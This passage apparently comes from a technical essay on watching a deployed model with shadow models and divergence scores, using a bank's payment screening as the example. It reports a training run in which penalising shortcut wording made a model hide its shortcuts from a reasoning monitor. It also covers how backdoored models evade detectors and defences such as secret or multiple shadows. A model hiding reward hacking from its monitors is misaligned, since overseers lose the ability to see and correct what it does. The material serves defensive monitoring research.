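Google reported an accidental example of training pressure in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good grade without properly doing the task) also reached the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model.

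Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that shortcut-related wording in the model's reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking.

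In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the amount of shortcut-related wording stayed about the same. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

The incident is only an analogy for a divergence score, since Google's run had no shadow model. Written reasoning may also be easier to change than a divergence score. A model can leave out a sentence and still take the same shortcut, but to lower an SAE's reconstruction error it has to change its activations, which might also change what it does. Models differ in how well they can control their reasoning, and Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any other current model. How well models can control a divergence score is an open question.

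Still, the same thing could happen with a divergence score. Suppose the bank adds a penalty for divergence to the deployed model's training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,d(x)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can reduce $d(x)$ by removing unusual behaviour or by changing how the model carries it out so that the shadow reproduces it, and the formula rewards both equally. An operator might be tempted to add such a penalty because it would also make the shadow more faithful on ordinary inputs and so reduce false alarms.

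### Possible defences

Some indirect evidence supports keeping the shadow secret. The attack designed with knowledge of the BaDExpert detector did better than the other six. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a different defence, which adds random noise to each input and averages the answers so that small changes to the input have little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare larger changes. Secrecy helps less if outsiders can test many payments and see which ones the bank holds, or train their own imitation of the deployed model. It doesn't help against a backdoor that the shadow has inherited.

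Using several different shadows makes sense, but nobody seems to have tested it against an attacker who expects it. BaDExpert's two copies usually worked better together than either did alone, which mildly supports the idea. If three shadows each missed 20% of attacks independently, all three would miss 0.8%, but shadows trained on the same answers could easily miss the same 20%. Each extra shadow also adds false alarms, so three that each flag 0.05% of normal payments could together flag up to 0.15%.

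The rule against training on the score has the most relevant evidence, although that evidence is about models' written reasoning. Dragan and Popa use the accidental run to explain why Google doesn't penalize the content of that reasoning. For a divergence monitor, the rule should also cover indirect pressure, such as dropping flagged examples from the training data or choosing the model version with the fewest alarms. An operator could keep one shadow away from the development team and use it only after launch. If its scores were much higher than those of the shadows used in development, that would suggest training had adapted to those shadows.

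Tests by Tang and colleagues partly support combining unrelated signals. When an attack made activations look normal, the detectors that compared outputs still identified 78–85% of models correctly. Functional attribution also worked on a language model trained to hide its activations from a different kind of detector. Tang and colleagues suggest combining detectors but didn't measure how well a combination works. Against their low-distance attack, no detector averaged more than about 61%, so a combination would have had little signal to use. The bank might gain more from a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as phoning the customer before releasing a large payment.
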